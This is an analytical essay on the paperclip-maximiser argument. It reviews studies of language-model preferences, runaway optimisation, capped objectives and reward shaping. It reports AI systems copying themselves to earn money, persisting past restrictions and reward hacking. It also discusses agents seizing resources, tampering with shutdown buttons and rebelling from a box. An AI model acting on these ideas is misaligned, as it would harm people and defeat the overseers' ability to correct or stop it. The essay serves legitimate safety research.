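Tarsney gives the best available answer to the sceptics, though only a partial one. Tarsney defines an agent's power as the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can bring about. If one option gives an agent everything that another does and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. If the option widens the range in every direction, as extra money or computing power might, every agent with any real preferences will choose it and will accept at least a small risk to get it. The utilities in these proofs all lie between 0 and 1, so the pursuit of power again doesn't depend on an objective without a ceiling.

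Real options are rarely so easy to rank. Tarsney proves that no notion of power can rank every pair of options and also predict what agents with unknown goals will choose. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves an equal chance of the other three. The other lets the agent raise the chance of any one outcome to 1/2 and leaves 1/6 for each of the rest. An agent that finds only one outcome bad prefers the first option, because it can rule that outcome out. An agent that finds only one outcome good prefers the second, because a 1/2 chance is better than 1/3. It makes no sense to ask which option gives more power without knowing something about the agent's goals.

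This difficulty mostly disappears when an agent could get absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about any outcome. Absolute power is at least as good as any other position for pursuing any goal, and a position close to it is nearly as good. Tarsney concludes that agents with a realistic chance of such power would find it tempting unless they were already doing very well or the likely losses from pursuing it were large. In a world with many powerful parties, where seizing control is dangerous and probably futile, instrumental convergence may be of very little use for predicting what agents will do.

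Carlsmith reaches a similar conclusion by considering how easily a system could take over. A system that could take over the world very easily, in many different ways, would run little risk of failing, and if it objected to one method, it could probably find another. It would then need to see only a little more value in having control than in the best alternative. This partly answers Thorstad's point about how much power agents would pursue, since a weak preference can be enough when an agent can gain enormous power with little effort or risk.

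It doesn't answer Thorstad's point about the bank. He would refuse to rob it even if success were certain, and a system that cared enough about people would refuse to disempower them for the same reason. But when an objective has no ceiling, caring enough is a very demanding standard. A fixed penalty for disempowering people would be subject to Thorstad's rapid swamping, because enough extra clips would outweigh it, just as they would outweigh the factory's penalty for fires.

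The catastrophic conclusion is therefore well supported for a planner that maximises a count and could easily seize control. Extending it to the systems that companies train requires evidence that training produces a similar aim and gives the system too little concern for people to restrain that aim. Neither Tarsney nor Carlsmith claims to have settled whether training does this. Tarsney doesn't argue that the goals of real systems will be close to random, and Carlsmith calls the case for expecting the incentives to favour a takeover "much less clear" than the case for expecting capable planners.

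## Whether today's language models behave like maximisers

A maximiser has a consistent ranking of outcomes and acts on it. The paperclip argument also requires that the ranking keep favouring larger amounts of something. Consistent preferences and unbounded accumulation can occur separately. A person with consistent preferences may still go home at five o'clock, and a stuck tap will flood a house even though it has no preferences. Researchers have looked for both in language models, mostly in separate experiments.

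### Fitting a utility function to a model's answers

Nobody writes a language model's utility function, so *Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tried to infer one from models' choices. The study used 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and asked 23 models which of two they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. The researchers repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because models don't always give the same answer.

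They then fitted a formula that allows for this noise. It treats the utility of each outcome as a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², and predicts that the model prefers x to y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ)/√(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below z. If the two means differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. If they differ by 2, it should choose x 98% of the time.

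The formula can produce numbers for any set of answers, even random ones, so the numbers are meaningful only if they predict the answers well. They predicted larger models' answers better. Larger models also gave fewer of the cyclic answers that money pumps exploit. Coin flips would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, while the largest models produced them in fewer than 1%.

Mazeika and colleagues also tested whether the models value gambles at their expected utility. They compared the fitted utility of a gamble, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing, with the average utility of its outcomes. The gap shrank as models became more capable, even when the question didn't include the odds. For example, the utility of a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election was close to the average utility of the individual candidates winning.

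The completeness axiom is hard to test with forced choices, because a model that must answer "A" or "B" cannot say that it can't compare the two. Mazeika and colleagues take more decisive answers as a sign of completeness, but a preferential gap and indifference could both produce a roughly even split of answers. Thornley's test, which added a dollar to the Fabergé egg, would distinguish them.

The models' choices between money now and money later fit a single fixed objective less well. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, chose between $1,000 now and other amounts later, and its answers followed a hyperbolic curve, as people's often do. On one such curve, money n months away is worth 1/(1 + n) of its face value. An agent that discounts this way prefers $1,000 today to $1,500 in a month, which is worth $750 to it. But it prefers $1,500 in 13 months to $1,000 in 12, because those are worth $107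 and $77. A year later, when that choice has become $1,000 today or $1,500 in a month, its preference reverses. This never happens to an agent with a constant discount factor.

### The shape of the curve

An orderly ranking can have a ceiling or not, as the threshold and count objectives showed. For quantities, such as a number of lives saved in a particular country, Mazeika and colleagues fitted the curve

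U(N) = a ln N + b

and often found a very good fit. On this curve, going from 10 to 20 lives adds as much utility as going from 1,000 to 2,000. The curve flattens, but it has no ceiling. (They also used it to calculate exchange rates between lives, and estimated that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.)

Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, used a curve with a peak. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each with an expected return μ and a standard deviation σ, both in per cent. To each model's choices they fitted the score

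μ − β(μ² + σ²)

where β measures dislike of risk. A pure money counter would have β = 0 and consider only the expected return. All twelve models had a positive β, from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one investment offers 5% with a standard deviation of 10%, and another offers 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. At Qwen's β the riskier investment wins by 7.8 to 4.6. At Ministral's it scores −3.6 and loses to the safer one's 3.6.

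This score is the expected value of x − βx², where x is the investment's actual return in percent. With β = 0.005, that utility peaks at a return of 100%, which implies that a model would rather double its money than triple it. That isn't a believable claim about the models, and the logarithm is no better evidence that they want unlimited quantities, because in both cases the researchers chose the formula and fitted it to moderate amounts. Buchanan and Foster's expected returns ran from 2% to 18%, and many curves that nearly match over that range differ widely far outside it.

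Within the range, the models' choices were mostly sensible. All twelve favoured an investment with a higher return and a lower risk over one that was worse on both. Eleven ranked at least 95% of the scored triples consistently, and the twelfth, Claude 4.5 Haiku, ranked 86% consistently.

But irrelevant details also affected the choices. When both options were the same investment, most models strongly favoured one label, usually the first. This doesn't matter when the options are identical, but it can decide a close choice. Adding a third investment that was clearly worse than the other two also changed how strongly the models preferred one of the original pair. For Gemma 4 31B, the average shift corresponds to a change in the odds by a factor of about 15. Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their strength is not.

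Fine-tuning, or further training, could also change the preferences. Llama 3.1 8B was fine-tuned towards a β of 0.0001 and, separately, 0.0045. On investments that weren't in the training data, the two versions showed a β of 0.000087 and 0.00456. At least in this narrow setting, a developer can deliberately produce a model that is very close to a money counter. The results cover immediate one-word answers, and a model that reasons first might choose differently.

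### Preferences that don't affect effort

Some of the rankings that Mazeika and colleagues found look worrying in light of the arguments about power. Larger models gave lower rankings to futures in which their own preferences had been reversed, especially their stronger ones. But they also tended to give lower rankings to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. Mazeika and colleagues caution that the result about reversed preferences doesn't show that today's models resist correction.

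The study did find some connection between rankings and free choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting from a certain museum they would save from a fire, the largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting is still answering a question about preferences, and a maximiser would also work harder for what it prefers.

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested that directly. They fitted utilities for seven models in the same way, and the utilities correctly predicted an average of 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked each model to write essays, grant proposal summaries, technical incident reports and translations from Chinese. The prompt presented each task as a competition and promised that, if the model's entry won, a sponsor would fund an outcome that the model ranked high in one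 version and low in the other. Three other language models, which didn't see the promise, judged which piece of writing was better.

Across 8,400 pairs, the entry written for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the comparisons that weren't ties, which is indistinguishable from chance. It did no better when the gap in utility was larger. The models wrote no better when they could save 1,000 lives than when nothing was at stake. Reasoning before writing made no difference on the essays, the only task where the researchers tried it.

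The same tasks and judges did pick up other influences:

| Change to the prompt | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome instead of a dispreferred one | 51.2% |
| Added plea to do excellent work | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer instead of "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome instead of none | 40.5% |

The models could therefore write better, and the judges could tell when they did. The models may have cared about the outcomes but not believed the sponsor was real. The last row is partial evidence against this, because the models did worse work when the sponsor would fund something harmful. But Zhou and Ackerman chose harmful causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid, and models trained this way could react to harmful text without believing the money was real.

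The factory planner automatically acts on its preference for more clips, but a language model's survey answers and the quality of its essays could be two habits that training shaped separately. Zhou and Ackerman's result suggests that the two are separate, at least for these outcomes. They didn't test the most advanced models, or preferences about anything closer to a model's ordinary work.

### Choosing the work itself

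In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) studied models' preferences about work by giving 20 models pairs of tasks. Each model had to choose one task from a pair and then start doing it.

In the first experiment, models chose between a shorter and a longer version of the same task, such as sorting 20 words or 40. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures, and others were creative, such as writing crossword clues. At the same length of output, models were usually more likely to choose the shorter version of a tedious task than of a creative one, and the difference was larger in more capable models. An agent that maximised the number of completed items would always choose the longer version.

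In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. Most of the questions came from real users of the website Quora, but the researchers added some designed to elicit what models write when they can write anything, which is usually something contemplative. Nearly every model preferred these "leisure" questions to every other kind. On the Elo scale, a rating system from chess, a model's favourite kind of question typically scored over 600 points higher than its least favourite. A 600-point gap means that the model picks the favourite 97% of the time. Models also avoided questions whose honest answer the user would not want to hear.

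The leisure result may partly reflect style, because a language model wrote the leisure questions, people wrote the others, and Wang and colleagues found elsewhere that models prefer well-written prompts. Models agreed less in the third experiment, which used tasks from 44 occupations, although most liked technical work and disliked real estate.

More capable models again had fewer cyclic preferences. Part of that trend comes from weak models that often pick whichever option is in a certain position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened for questions and nearly disappeared for occupational tasks.

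The models also got free time with a computer and internet access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw fractals and run Conway's Game of Life, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. More capable models used more turns and did more in each session. Because every session ended after at most ten turns, the experiment can't show whether a model left alone would eventually decide it had done enough.

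Together, these studies suggest that language models have something like a utility function, but only in a limited sense. A fitted function summarises many of their choices well, and does so better for more capable models. It doesn't reliably describe what the models work towards, and none of the experiments shows that they pursue unlimited amounts of anything.

### Adopting an objective from the prompt

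The paperclip story depends on an agent that exactly follows the objective its owner gives it. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models can do this in medical diagnosis.

A model read a patient's details and then diagnosed the disease, ruled it out or deferred the decision. The best choice depends on the probability p that the patient is ill and on the penalty for each mistake. Suppose the penalty is 1 for a false alarm, 4 for a missed illness and 0.5 for deferring. The expected penalty is then 1 − p for diagnosing the disease and 4p for ruling it out. The model should diagnose the disease if p is above 0.5, rule it out if p is below 0.125, and otherwise defer.

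Yamin and colleagues asked each model for p and, separately, for a decision. They worked out which costs best explained the model's decisions and asked it what costs it was using. The table shows how often the model's decision was best under each set of costs. For the last column, the prompt also contained the model's earlier estimate of p.

| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs fitted to its decisions | Fitted costs, with p in the prompt |
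|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 95% |

The models' own reports predicted their decisions poorly. The results in the middle column are weaker than they look, because in some settings the models almost always deferred, which a very low cost of deferring easily explains. The results in the last column are more impressive, but putting p in the prompt also changed the fitted costs, in effect making the models more reluctant to defer.

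When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted costs usually moved in the right direction, but often fell short of the stated costs or overshot them. They moved the wrong way in 12.5% of settings for GPT-5 with high reasoning, and in 25% with minimal reasoning. This is some evidence against the view that a language model literally maximises whatever formula it is given. However, a model may also follow a stated limit imperfectly.

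### Holding a quantity at its target

In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested whether language models stop when they have enough. They put two small models, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, in four simple simulations, with ten runs of 100 steps in each. At every step the model saw the current state, replied with one or two whole numbers and received a reward.

- **Sustainability.** The model harvests potatoes, and the more it leaves, the more grow back.
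- **One target.** The model eats to keep an internal level close to a target, while random changes push the level up and down.
- **Two targets.** The model does the same for two independent levels at once.
- **Two totals.** The model divides up to 10 units per step between two goods. More is always better, but each extra unit of a good earns less than the one before, so it should keep the two roughly balanced.

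Both models rarely failed on the single target. They did worse on the harvest, where neither settled into a steady routine. Claude 3.5 Haiku took too much. In one run, GPT-4o mini kept cycling through harvests of 2, 3 and 4, even though the potatoes had grown back to the same full stock each time.

With two targets, both models sometimes drove one level far past its target. The most extreme run was one of GPT-4o mini's, where the target for each level was 100:

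| Step | Units of B consumed | Distance of A from target | Distance of B from target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 26 | 20 | −4 | +284 |
| 35 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 47 | 85 | +2 | +1,038 |
| 99 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The model could not consume a negative amount, so it could lower a level only by consuming nothing and waiting. It did this correctly for level A throughout the run. In another run, it kept both levels near their targets for about 40 steps, but then B began to climb and eventually rose more than 200 above its target.

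With two totals, the models often put everything into one good. In one run Claude 3.5 Haiku started with a fairly even split, drifted towards good A, and from step 11 put all 10 units into A at every step shown. It finished with 1,076 units of A and 154 of B. If the reward followed the logarithm of each total, one more unit of B would by then have added about seven times as much reward as one more unit of A. Telling the models that balance was beneficial improved their performance but didn't prevent these failures.

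### Maximising or counting upwards

Pihlakas and Kuriakose say that the failures "systematically resemble runaway optimisers", but they don't claim to know the cause. They suggest four possible explanations:

1. The model continues the pattern of its own recent actions and loses sight of the instructions.
2. When it is uncertain, it falls back on a habit of maximising, which it may have learned in training.
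3. Training adds up separate rewards in a way that makes it worthwhile to pursue one and neglect the rest, and the model carries this over.
4. Long repetitive tasks gradually shift the model's internal state and make its behaviour more erratic, a little like boredom or fatigue in people.

The numbers in the extreme run support the first explanation, at least for the later steps. The supply was unlimited and the prompt set no maximum on how much the model could consume, so a system maximising B could have requested a million units at once. GPT-4o mini instead requested 15, then 20, 25, 30 and 35, and by the end 310, 315, 320 and 325, which looks like counting in fives.

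Pattern-copying explains less well why the model began to consume more of B when B was already above its target. A habit of maximising could have started the increase, and the prompt may have encouraged one, since it ended with an instruction to "optimise for the best rewards". Pihlakas and Kuriakose kept the full history of earlier steps in the prompt, although the tasks didn't strictly require it. Removing that history would be fairly simple and could help to separate the explanations. If the runaways disappeared when the model was given only the current state, copying would be the likely cause.

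For the owner of a real system, 11,000 unwanted units are a problem whatever produced them. The cause matters more for predicting how later models will behave. Better models would probably be less likely to copy a pattern that no longer makes sense, but a real tendency to maximise could become more dangerous as models got better at maximising.

*BioBlue* gives little basis for either prediction. Both models it tested date from 2024, and the revised version of February 2026 adds no newer ones. Pihlakas and Kuriakose wanted to illustrate kinds of failure, so they printed selected stretches from runs that went wrong. They didn't report how often each failure occurred, though they published the raw logs, so others could count. The experiments show that a language model can understand a target, hold it for dozens of steps and then overshoot it enormously, but not that this is common or that current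 models still do it.

### Instrumental goals and persistence

He, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Paperclip Maximizer*, looked for a different sign of maximising, the pursuit of instrumental goals. They suspected that models trained directly by reinforcement learning, such as OpenAI's o1, would pursue such goals more readily than models trained on human preferences, and built a set of test tasks called InstrumentalEval to compare them. In one early case, a model asked to make money started to copy itself.

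Such a case is evidence that a model can devise the kind of plan that the paperclip argument predicts. It isn't evidence of whether the model's goal is bounded, because extra copies would help to earn a fixed sum as well as an unlimited one. In October 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their agents had persisted with a task instead of stopping at a restriction. This doesn't show an unbounded goal either, since Russell's robot would also persist in the limited task of fetching coffee.

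## Objectives with a cap, a target or diminishing returns

Giving AI systems only limited tasks, such as fetching one cup of coffee, looks like an easy way to avoid a paperclip maximiser. For example, the factory owner could replace the count objective with the threshold objective. The agent would still maximise its score, but clips beyond the first thousand would no longer raise it.

### Never quite certain

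The agent can't be sure how many non-defective paperclips are in the warehouse, so it maximises the probability that there are at least 1,000. In a passage from *Superintelligence* (2014) quoted by the philosopher John Danaher for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, Bostrom objects that a sensible agent would "never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because its evidence could always be misleading. It should therefore keep making paperclips. Bostrom also imagines it building a huge computer to look for obscure ways in which it might have failed.

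Suppose the agent has filled the order and is 99% sure of it. A recount would catch nine out of ten shortfalls, and the agent would fix any it found. One recount raises its expected score to 0.999, a second to 0.9999 and a third to 0.99999. Each recount adds a tenth as much as the one before, but the gain never reaches zero.

Spare clips help in the same way. If each clip has a 1% chance of being too weak to count, a batch of exactly 1,000 will almost certainly fall short. The agent's chance of meeting the threshold is 57% with 1,010 clips and 99.8% with 1,020, and with 1,030 the risk of a shortfall is below one in a million. An owner would welcome the first 20 or 30 spares, but this objective never gives the agent a reason to stop adding more.

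Nate Soares, then director of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes the same point in the talk *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, using the enchanted broom from Disney's *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse wants the broom to fill a cauldron, and it scores 1 if the cauldron is full and 0 if it is empty. Once the cauldron is full, extra buckets don't raise the score. But a broom that is 99.9% sure of success and has resources to spare will keep fetching water, in case the cauldron leaks or "full" means slightly above the brim. Soares attributes this to the broom maximising the probability that the cauldron is full, and to a score that omits other things Mickey cares about, such as whether the workshop floods.

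The objection assumes that another check doesn't lower the agent's score. If the objective subtracted 0.0005 for every recount, the agent would stop after two, because a third adds only 0.00009. A penalty on time or energy would work less well, since a more capable agent needs less of both for each recount and would do more of them.

Deadlines also help. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, suggests short time horizons and goals that take few resources to fulfil. If the score depends on the number of clips in stock at six o'clock today, nothing the agent does after six can change it. If the order repeats, such as 1,000 clips every year, an agent that seizes a city's power supply to recheck this year's clips risks being switched off and missing later orders.

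### Long shots and safe bets

A cap makes a large difference to the gambles that an agent accepts. Suppose the agent has a 99% chance of having 1,000 clips and a 1% chance of having none, and can choose one of these plans:

| Plan | Expected count | Expected threshold score |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing more | 990 | 0.99 |
| Recount for free | 999 | 0.999 |
| Stake the stock on a 1% chance of a trillion clips | 10 billion | 0.01 |
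| Seize a steelworks: 98% chance of a billion clips, otherwise none | 980 million | 0.98 |
| Seize a steelworks: 99.95% chance of a billion clips, otherwise none | 999.5 million | 0.9995 |

The count agent risks everything for the trillion, but the threshold agent rejects that gamble, along with a seizure that works 98% of the time. It would accept the free recount, which raises its chance of success from 99% to 99.9%, but it prefers the most reliable seizure. It does so even though that seizure scores only 0.0005 higher than the recount, because the score does not include the loss to the steelworks' owners.

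A cap therefore makes long shots unattractive to an agent, but not small gains at other people's expense. The threshold agent seizes the steelworks only if that plan is less likely to fail than the best harmless one. Greater capability could favor either plan, because it makes a seizure more reliable but also leaves less doubt after a simple count of the clips. As long as people can fight back, counting the clips again is probably less likely to fail than a seizure, so the cap does protect people against an agent of moderate power.

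That protection depends on the agent already being likely to succeed. If its machines break down and repairing them gives it a 5% chance of finishing the order, it will prefer a theft with a 40% chance. It would even give up a guaranteed 999 clips for a 1% chance of 1,000, because 999 clips score nothing. A smooth curve such as n/(n + 1,000) removes this jump in score, since 999 clips score almost as much as 1,000.

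With a smooth curve, the agent's uncertainty about its distance from the ceiling can dominate its plans. Suppose it is 99.9% sure that the warehouse holds a million clips, and thinks that otherwise the warehouse is empty. One more clip adds about 0.000000001 to the score in a full warehouse and about 0.001 in an empty one. After weighting by probability, the empty warehouse contributes about 1,000 times as much to the expected gain, so the agent will plan almost entirely for a situation it thinks is very unlikely. Bostrom's recounting agent also plans for an unlikely situation, because a recount helps only if there are fewer clips than ordered.

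Like the coffee robot, a capped agent also has a reason to stop people switching it off before it finishes. Soares considers including shutdown in the score, so that the agent earns 1 for completing its task if nobody has pressed the off button and 1 for shutting down if somebody has. If the agent has a 90% chance of completing the task but is certain it can shut down, its expected score is higher when somebody presses the button, so it has a reason to provoke them into pressing it. A designer can add a correction that makes the two expected scores equal. The agent then has no reason to tamper with the button, but it also has no reason to keep the button working, and would approve an update that deleted the button's code. Soares knew of no way to combine the task and shutdown goals that would both remove the reason to tamper with the button and give the agent a reason to keep it working.

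### Paying a cautious agent

A capped agent's dislike of long shots could be useful even if its goal is a bad one. Shulman gives an early version of this idea in *Risk-averse preferences as AGI safety technique*. Salamon, presenting their joint work in *Risk-averse preferences as an AGI safety technique*, starts with an AI confined to a box that puts its chance of escaping at 80%. An AI that values resources in proportion to their amount would try to escape for a large enough prize, but one that gets most of the possible value from a modest, reliable reward might stay.

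Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) works out the size of the payment. It recommends that developers try to train AI systems to value their wealth w, in dollars, roughly according to

u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw)

which rises towards 1. A larger α makes the system more cautious. Suppose α is 0.01, a rebellion has a 50% chance of success, and a failed rebellion leaves the system with nothing. The system also thinks there is only a 51% chance that people would really pay what they promised. Rebellion is worth at most 0.5, however large the prize. Cooperation is worth 0.51 × (1 − e^(−0.01x)) for a promised payment of x, which exceeds 0.5 when x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to about 10 cents a day. A system that valued resources in proportion to their amount would want more than half the universe.

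The ceiling matters more here than the diminishing returns. Suppose the system's utility were ln(1 + w), which has diminishing returns but no ceiling, and a successful rebellion were worth 10³⁰ dollars. With the same odds, the system would demand about 2.6 × 10²⁹ dollars not to rebel, or about a quarter of what a successful rebellion would be worth.

Forethought's curve also avoids the warehouse problem in many cases. Existing wealth shrinks the value of every additional gain by the same factor, so it doesn't change which gamble the system prefers. A system that doesn't know how much wealth it has can therefore ignore that uncertainty, as long as the gains on offer don't depend on its wealth.

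Developers would not have to set α exactly. At 0.000001, the system is almost neutral about gambles of $1,000, and the necessary payment rises to about $3.94 million, or roughly $1,000 a day, which could still be affordable for a very capable system. But too much caution can lead the system to steal. With an α of 0.01, it prefers a 51% chance of $394 to a 99% chance of stealing $10, but with an α of 1 it would steal the $10.

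The method works only if the system thinks that payment is more likely than a successful rebellion. Forethought accepts that this may fail for an extremely powerful system, and hopes that people can first pay weaker ones to reveal any misalignment and help with safety research. The method also requires training to produce a general attitude to resources. Buchanan and Foster's fine-tuning of Llama shifted the model's attitude to risk in brief choices between investments, which is encouraging, but those choices are very different from a decision about rebellion. A very cautious system might also be less useful for work that involves risk, such as running a company, though Forethought points out that people are usually risk-averse too and still do useful work for pay.

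### Penalising excess

Under the target objective, −(n − 1,000)², a trillion clips would score about −10²⁴, so the agent would not want them even for free.

Roland Pihlakas, who co-wrote *BioBlue*, recommends objectives of this kind by analogy with homeostasis, in which living things keep temperature, hunger and other variables within a healthy range. An animal that keeps eating long after it is full harms itself. Pihlakas argues that an agent built this way would actively avoid excess, whereas a threshold agent is indifferent to it, and that it could rest once all its variables were in range.

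For an agent that is unsure of n, the expected score splits into two parts:

expected score = −(average n − 1,000)² − variance of n

In the example with weak clips, the best plan is to make 1,010 clips, which gives an average of 999.9 sound clips and a variance of about 10, for a score of about −10. Making 1,020 lowers the score to about −106, so this agent, unlike the threshold agent, has a reason to stop.

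Once the average is right, the agent can raise its score only by reducing the variance, which a capable agent could do in unwelcome ways. If customers take and return clips so that the stock varies with a standard deviation of 5, the agent loses 25 points, which it can regain by locking the doors. When the owner's truck collects the order, the stock will drop to zero and the score to minus a million, so the agent has a strong reason to block the gate. Pihlakas replies to such examples that someone who orders clips normally expects to take them away, so the order doesn't require the stock to stay at its target forever. That is correct, but the owner has to notice this difference when writing the objective.

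The target objective also has a maximum but no minimum. If the agent sees a 1% chance that a vandal will dump a million clips in the warehouse, its expected loss is about 10 billion points. It would sacrifice an enormous amount of anything else it valued to prevent this, and a blackmailer could exploit that. Limiting the penalty would help, but the agent would then be indifferent to any further excess once the penalty reached its limit.

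Some designers would add a mild aversion to effort, so that the agent doesn't build a fortress around its clips for a tiny gain. One objection is that the agent could, with little effort, run a copy of itself without the aversion and let the copy build the fortress. Pihlakas answers that copying takes effort too, and that an agent with several goals would count the damage the copy did to its other goals. This answer works only if those goals cover the damage. Writing down a target also doesn't ensure that a trained model will keep to it, as the runaway levels in *BioBlue* showed.

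### Several goals in one formula

Most owners care about more than one thing, so how a formula combines goals matters as well as the shape of each goal's term. Suppose the agent has ten hours to divide between making clips (a hours) and maintaining the machines (b hours), and the owner gives clips a weight of 3 and maintenance a weight of 2.

| Hours on clips (a) | Hours on maintenance (b) | 3a + 2b | 3 ln a + 2 ln b |
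|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 30 | −∞ |
| 9 | 1 | 29 | 6.59 |
| 6 | 4 | 26 | 8.15 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 8.05 |
| 1 | 9 | 21 | 4.39 |

Under the linear sum, moving an hour from maintenance to clips always gains 1 point, even if it is the last hour of maintenance. The agent therefore spends all ten hours on clips, and would do the same if the weights were 2.01 and 2. Under the logarithmic sum, extra clip-making is worth 3/a per hour and extra maintenance 2/b, where a and b are the hours already spent on each. These values are equal at 6 and 4 hours, so each goal gets time in proportion to its weight. Squared penalties also discourage neglecting one goal, since missing two targets by 2 units each loses 8 points in total, while missing one by 4 loses 16.

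This balance covers only the goals in the formula, and a goal with a tiny weight still gets very little, as the factory's safety margin did.

Logarithms don't limit the total resources the agent takes either, since it still takes more as they become easier to get. It might seize other people's factories and run them in a perfectly balanced way. A logarithm also has no lower bound, so any plan with some chance of zero maintenance has an expected score of minus infinity. If every plan has such a chance, the agent can't rank them. Using ln(1 + b) avoids this problem.

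Pihlakas suggests combining the two shapes, with targets for things like bodily needs and logarithms for resources such as money. The squared penalties would then usually outweigh the desire for more resources. For example, multiplying the agent's money by a thousand adds 6.9 points, while missing a target by 3 units subtracts 9. But the result depends on the units. If the designer measured the target variable in thousands, the same miss would subtract only 0.000009, and the agent would choose the money.

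### Rewards that level off during training

The clearest tests of capped rewards have been in language model training, where the cap is meant to limit overoptimisation. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recommend a bounded reward that rises quickly at first and then levels off. They argue that very high scores are less reliable signs of quality, and that very large rewards disrupt the critic, a second network that learns to predict the return. The critic's predictions are used during training to measure whether an answer did better than expected.

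Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score of the policy's answer with the score of a reference model's answer to the same prompt:

training reward = σ(r − r_ref)

By the Bradley–Terry formula, this reward is the reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the policy's answer. The two scores are usually close at the start of training, so the reward is about 0.5, where the curve is steepest. A lead of 2 points raises it to 0.88, a lead of 5 to 0.993 and a lead of 10 to 0.99995.

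Levelling off matters a great deal when there is also a KL penalty. If two answers are equally likely under the reference model, but one has a lead of 5 and the other a lead of 10, the best policy for the raw scores makes the second answer e¹⁰⁰⁰ times as likely as the first at a penalty strength of 0.005, which Fu and colleagues used. With PAR, the second answer is only 3.8 times as likely. The threshold agent had no reason to pass up a tiny gain, but here the policy gives one up if pursuing it would raise the penalty by more than the gain. A bounded reward also rules out the heavy-tailed scores in Kwa and colleagues' theorem, since an answer that the policy gives 1% of the time can add at most 0.01 to the average reward.

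Fu and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, for two epochs with every score capped at a ceiling, such as 5.0. Lower ceilings reduced the raw scores but improved the answers, based on another language model's comparisons with the starting model's answers. Raising the KL penalty from 0.01 to 0.1 had a similar effect. Fu and colleagues plotted these results as curves and did not report the final figures.

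They did report figures for a comparison of several methods after one epoch. The win rates below are against the starting model and adjust for length:

| Reward in training | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 50% | 4.56 |
| Raw score | 0.1% | 1.93 |
| Raw score, clipped to one standard deviation around its running mean | 0% | 1.26 |
| Raw score, rescaled between its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 4.88 |
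| PAR | 70.8% | 5.06 |

Training on the raw score ruined the model. In one example, a user asked how the price of a Caribbean trip compared with that of a Las Vegas trip, and the model praised Caribbean beaches and resorts at length without comparing prices.

The clipped reward was also bounded, but it did no better. Its limits followed the running mean, so the ceiling could rise with the scores, which may be why it failed. The rescaling method's limits also move, but only outwards, so the same increase in score counts for less as the range widens. In a second epoch of training, that method's win rate fell, while PAR's stayed high.

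Fu and colleagues also proved that bounded rewards limit the variance of the return. The limit is 1/(1 − γ)², which is a million at their discount factor of 0.999. The theorem therefore does little to explain these results, and the experiments are much stronger evidence.

A second set of experiments used different data, four base models and several training algorithms. With the same algorithm as before, training on raw scores eventually drove Gemma2-9B's win rate to zero and also made Llama 3.1 8B collapse, while PAR kept both stable. Qwen3-4B did not collapse with either reward. PAR helped less with GRPO, an algorithm that has no critic and judges each answer against others to the same prompt. With GRPO, Llama's win rate ended at about 0.62 with PAR and 0.52 with raw scores, while Qwen's ended at 0.81 with PAR and 0.84 with raw scores. Fu and colleagues take this as support for their view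 that PAR helps largely by steadying the critic. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards within each group, which can restore tiny differences near the ceiling to full size.

Language models made most of these judgements. Two of the researchers judged 200 comparisons from the PAR runs and preferred the trained model's answer 70% and 71.5% of the time, close to the automatic judge's 68.5%. The tests cover only dialogue, where DPO often did as well or better, reaching a win rate of about 0.74 on Llama.

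How quickly the reward should level off is still an open question. In the PAR experiments, the reward model's estimated preferences matched the judged win rates well only up to about 0.8, which corresponds to a reward lead of about 1.4 points. PAR still gives slightly more reward beyond that point, so it slows overoptimisation without correcting the errors that cause it. It did little to improve the best model found during training. Its main benefit was that the answers stayed good for longer, which gave engineers more time to stop training.

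## Decision rules that stop short of maximising

The threshold agent kept recounting its clips because it always chose the plan with the highest expected score, however small the gain. Its owner could also change that decision rule and keep the objective the same.

### Good enough

The economist Herbert Simon described one alternative to maximising in the 1950s. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) summarises it as taking the first action whose value exceeds some threshold. An agent that chooses this way is called a satisficer.

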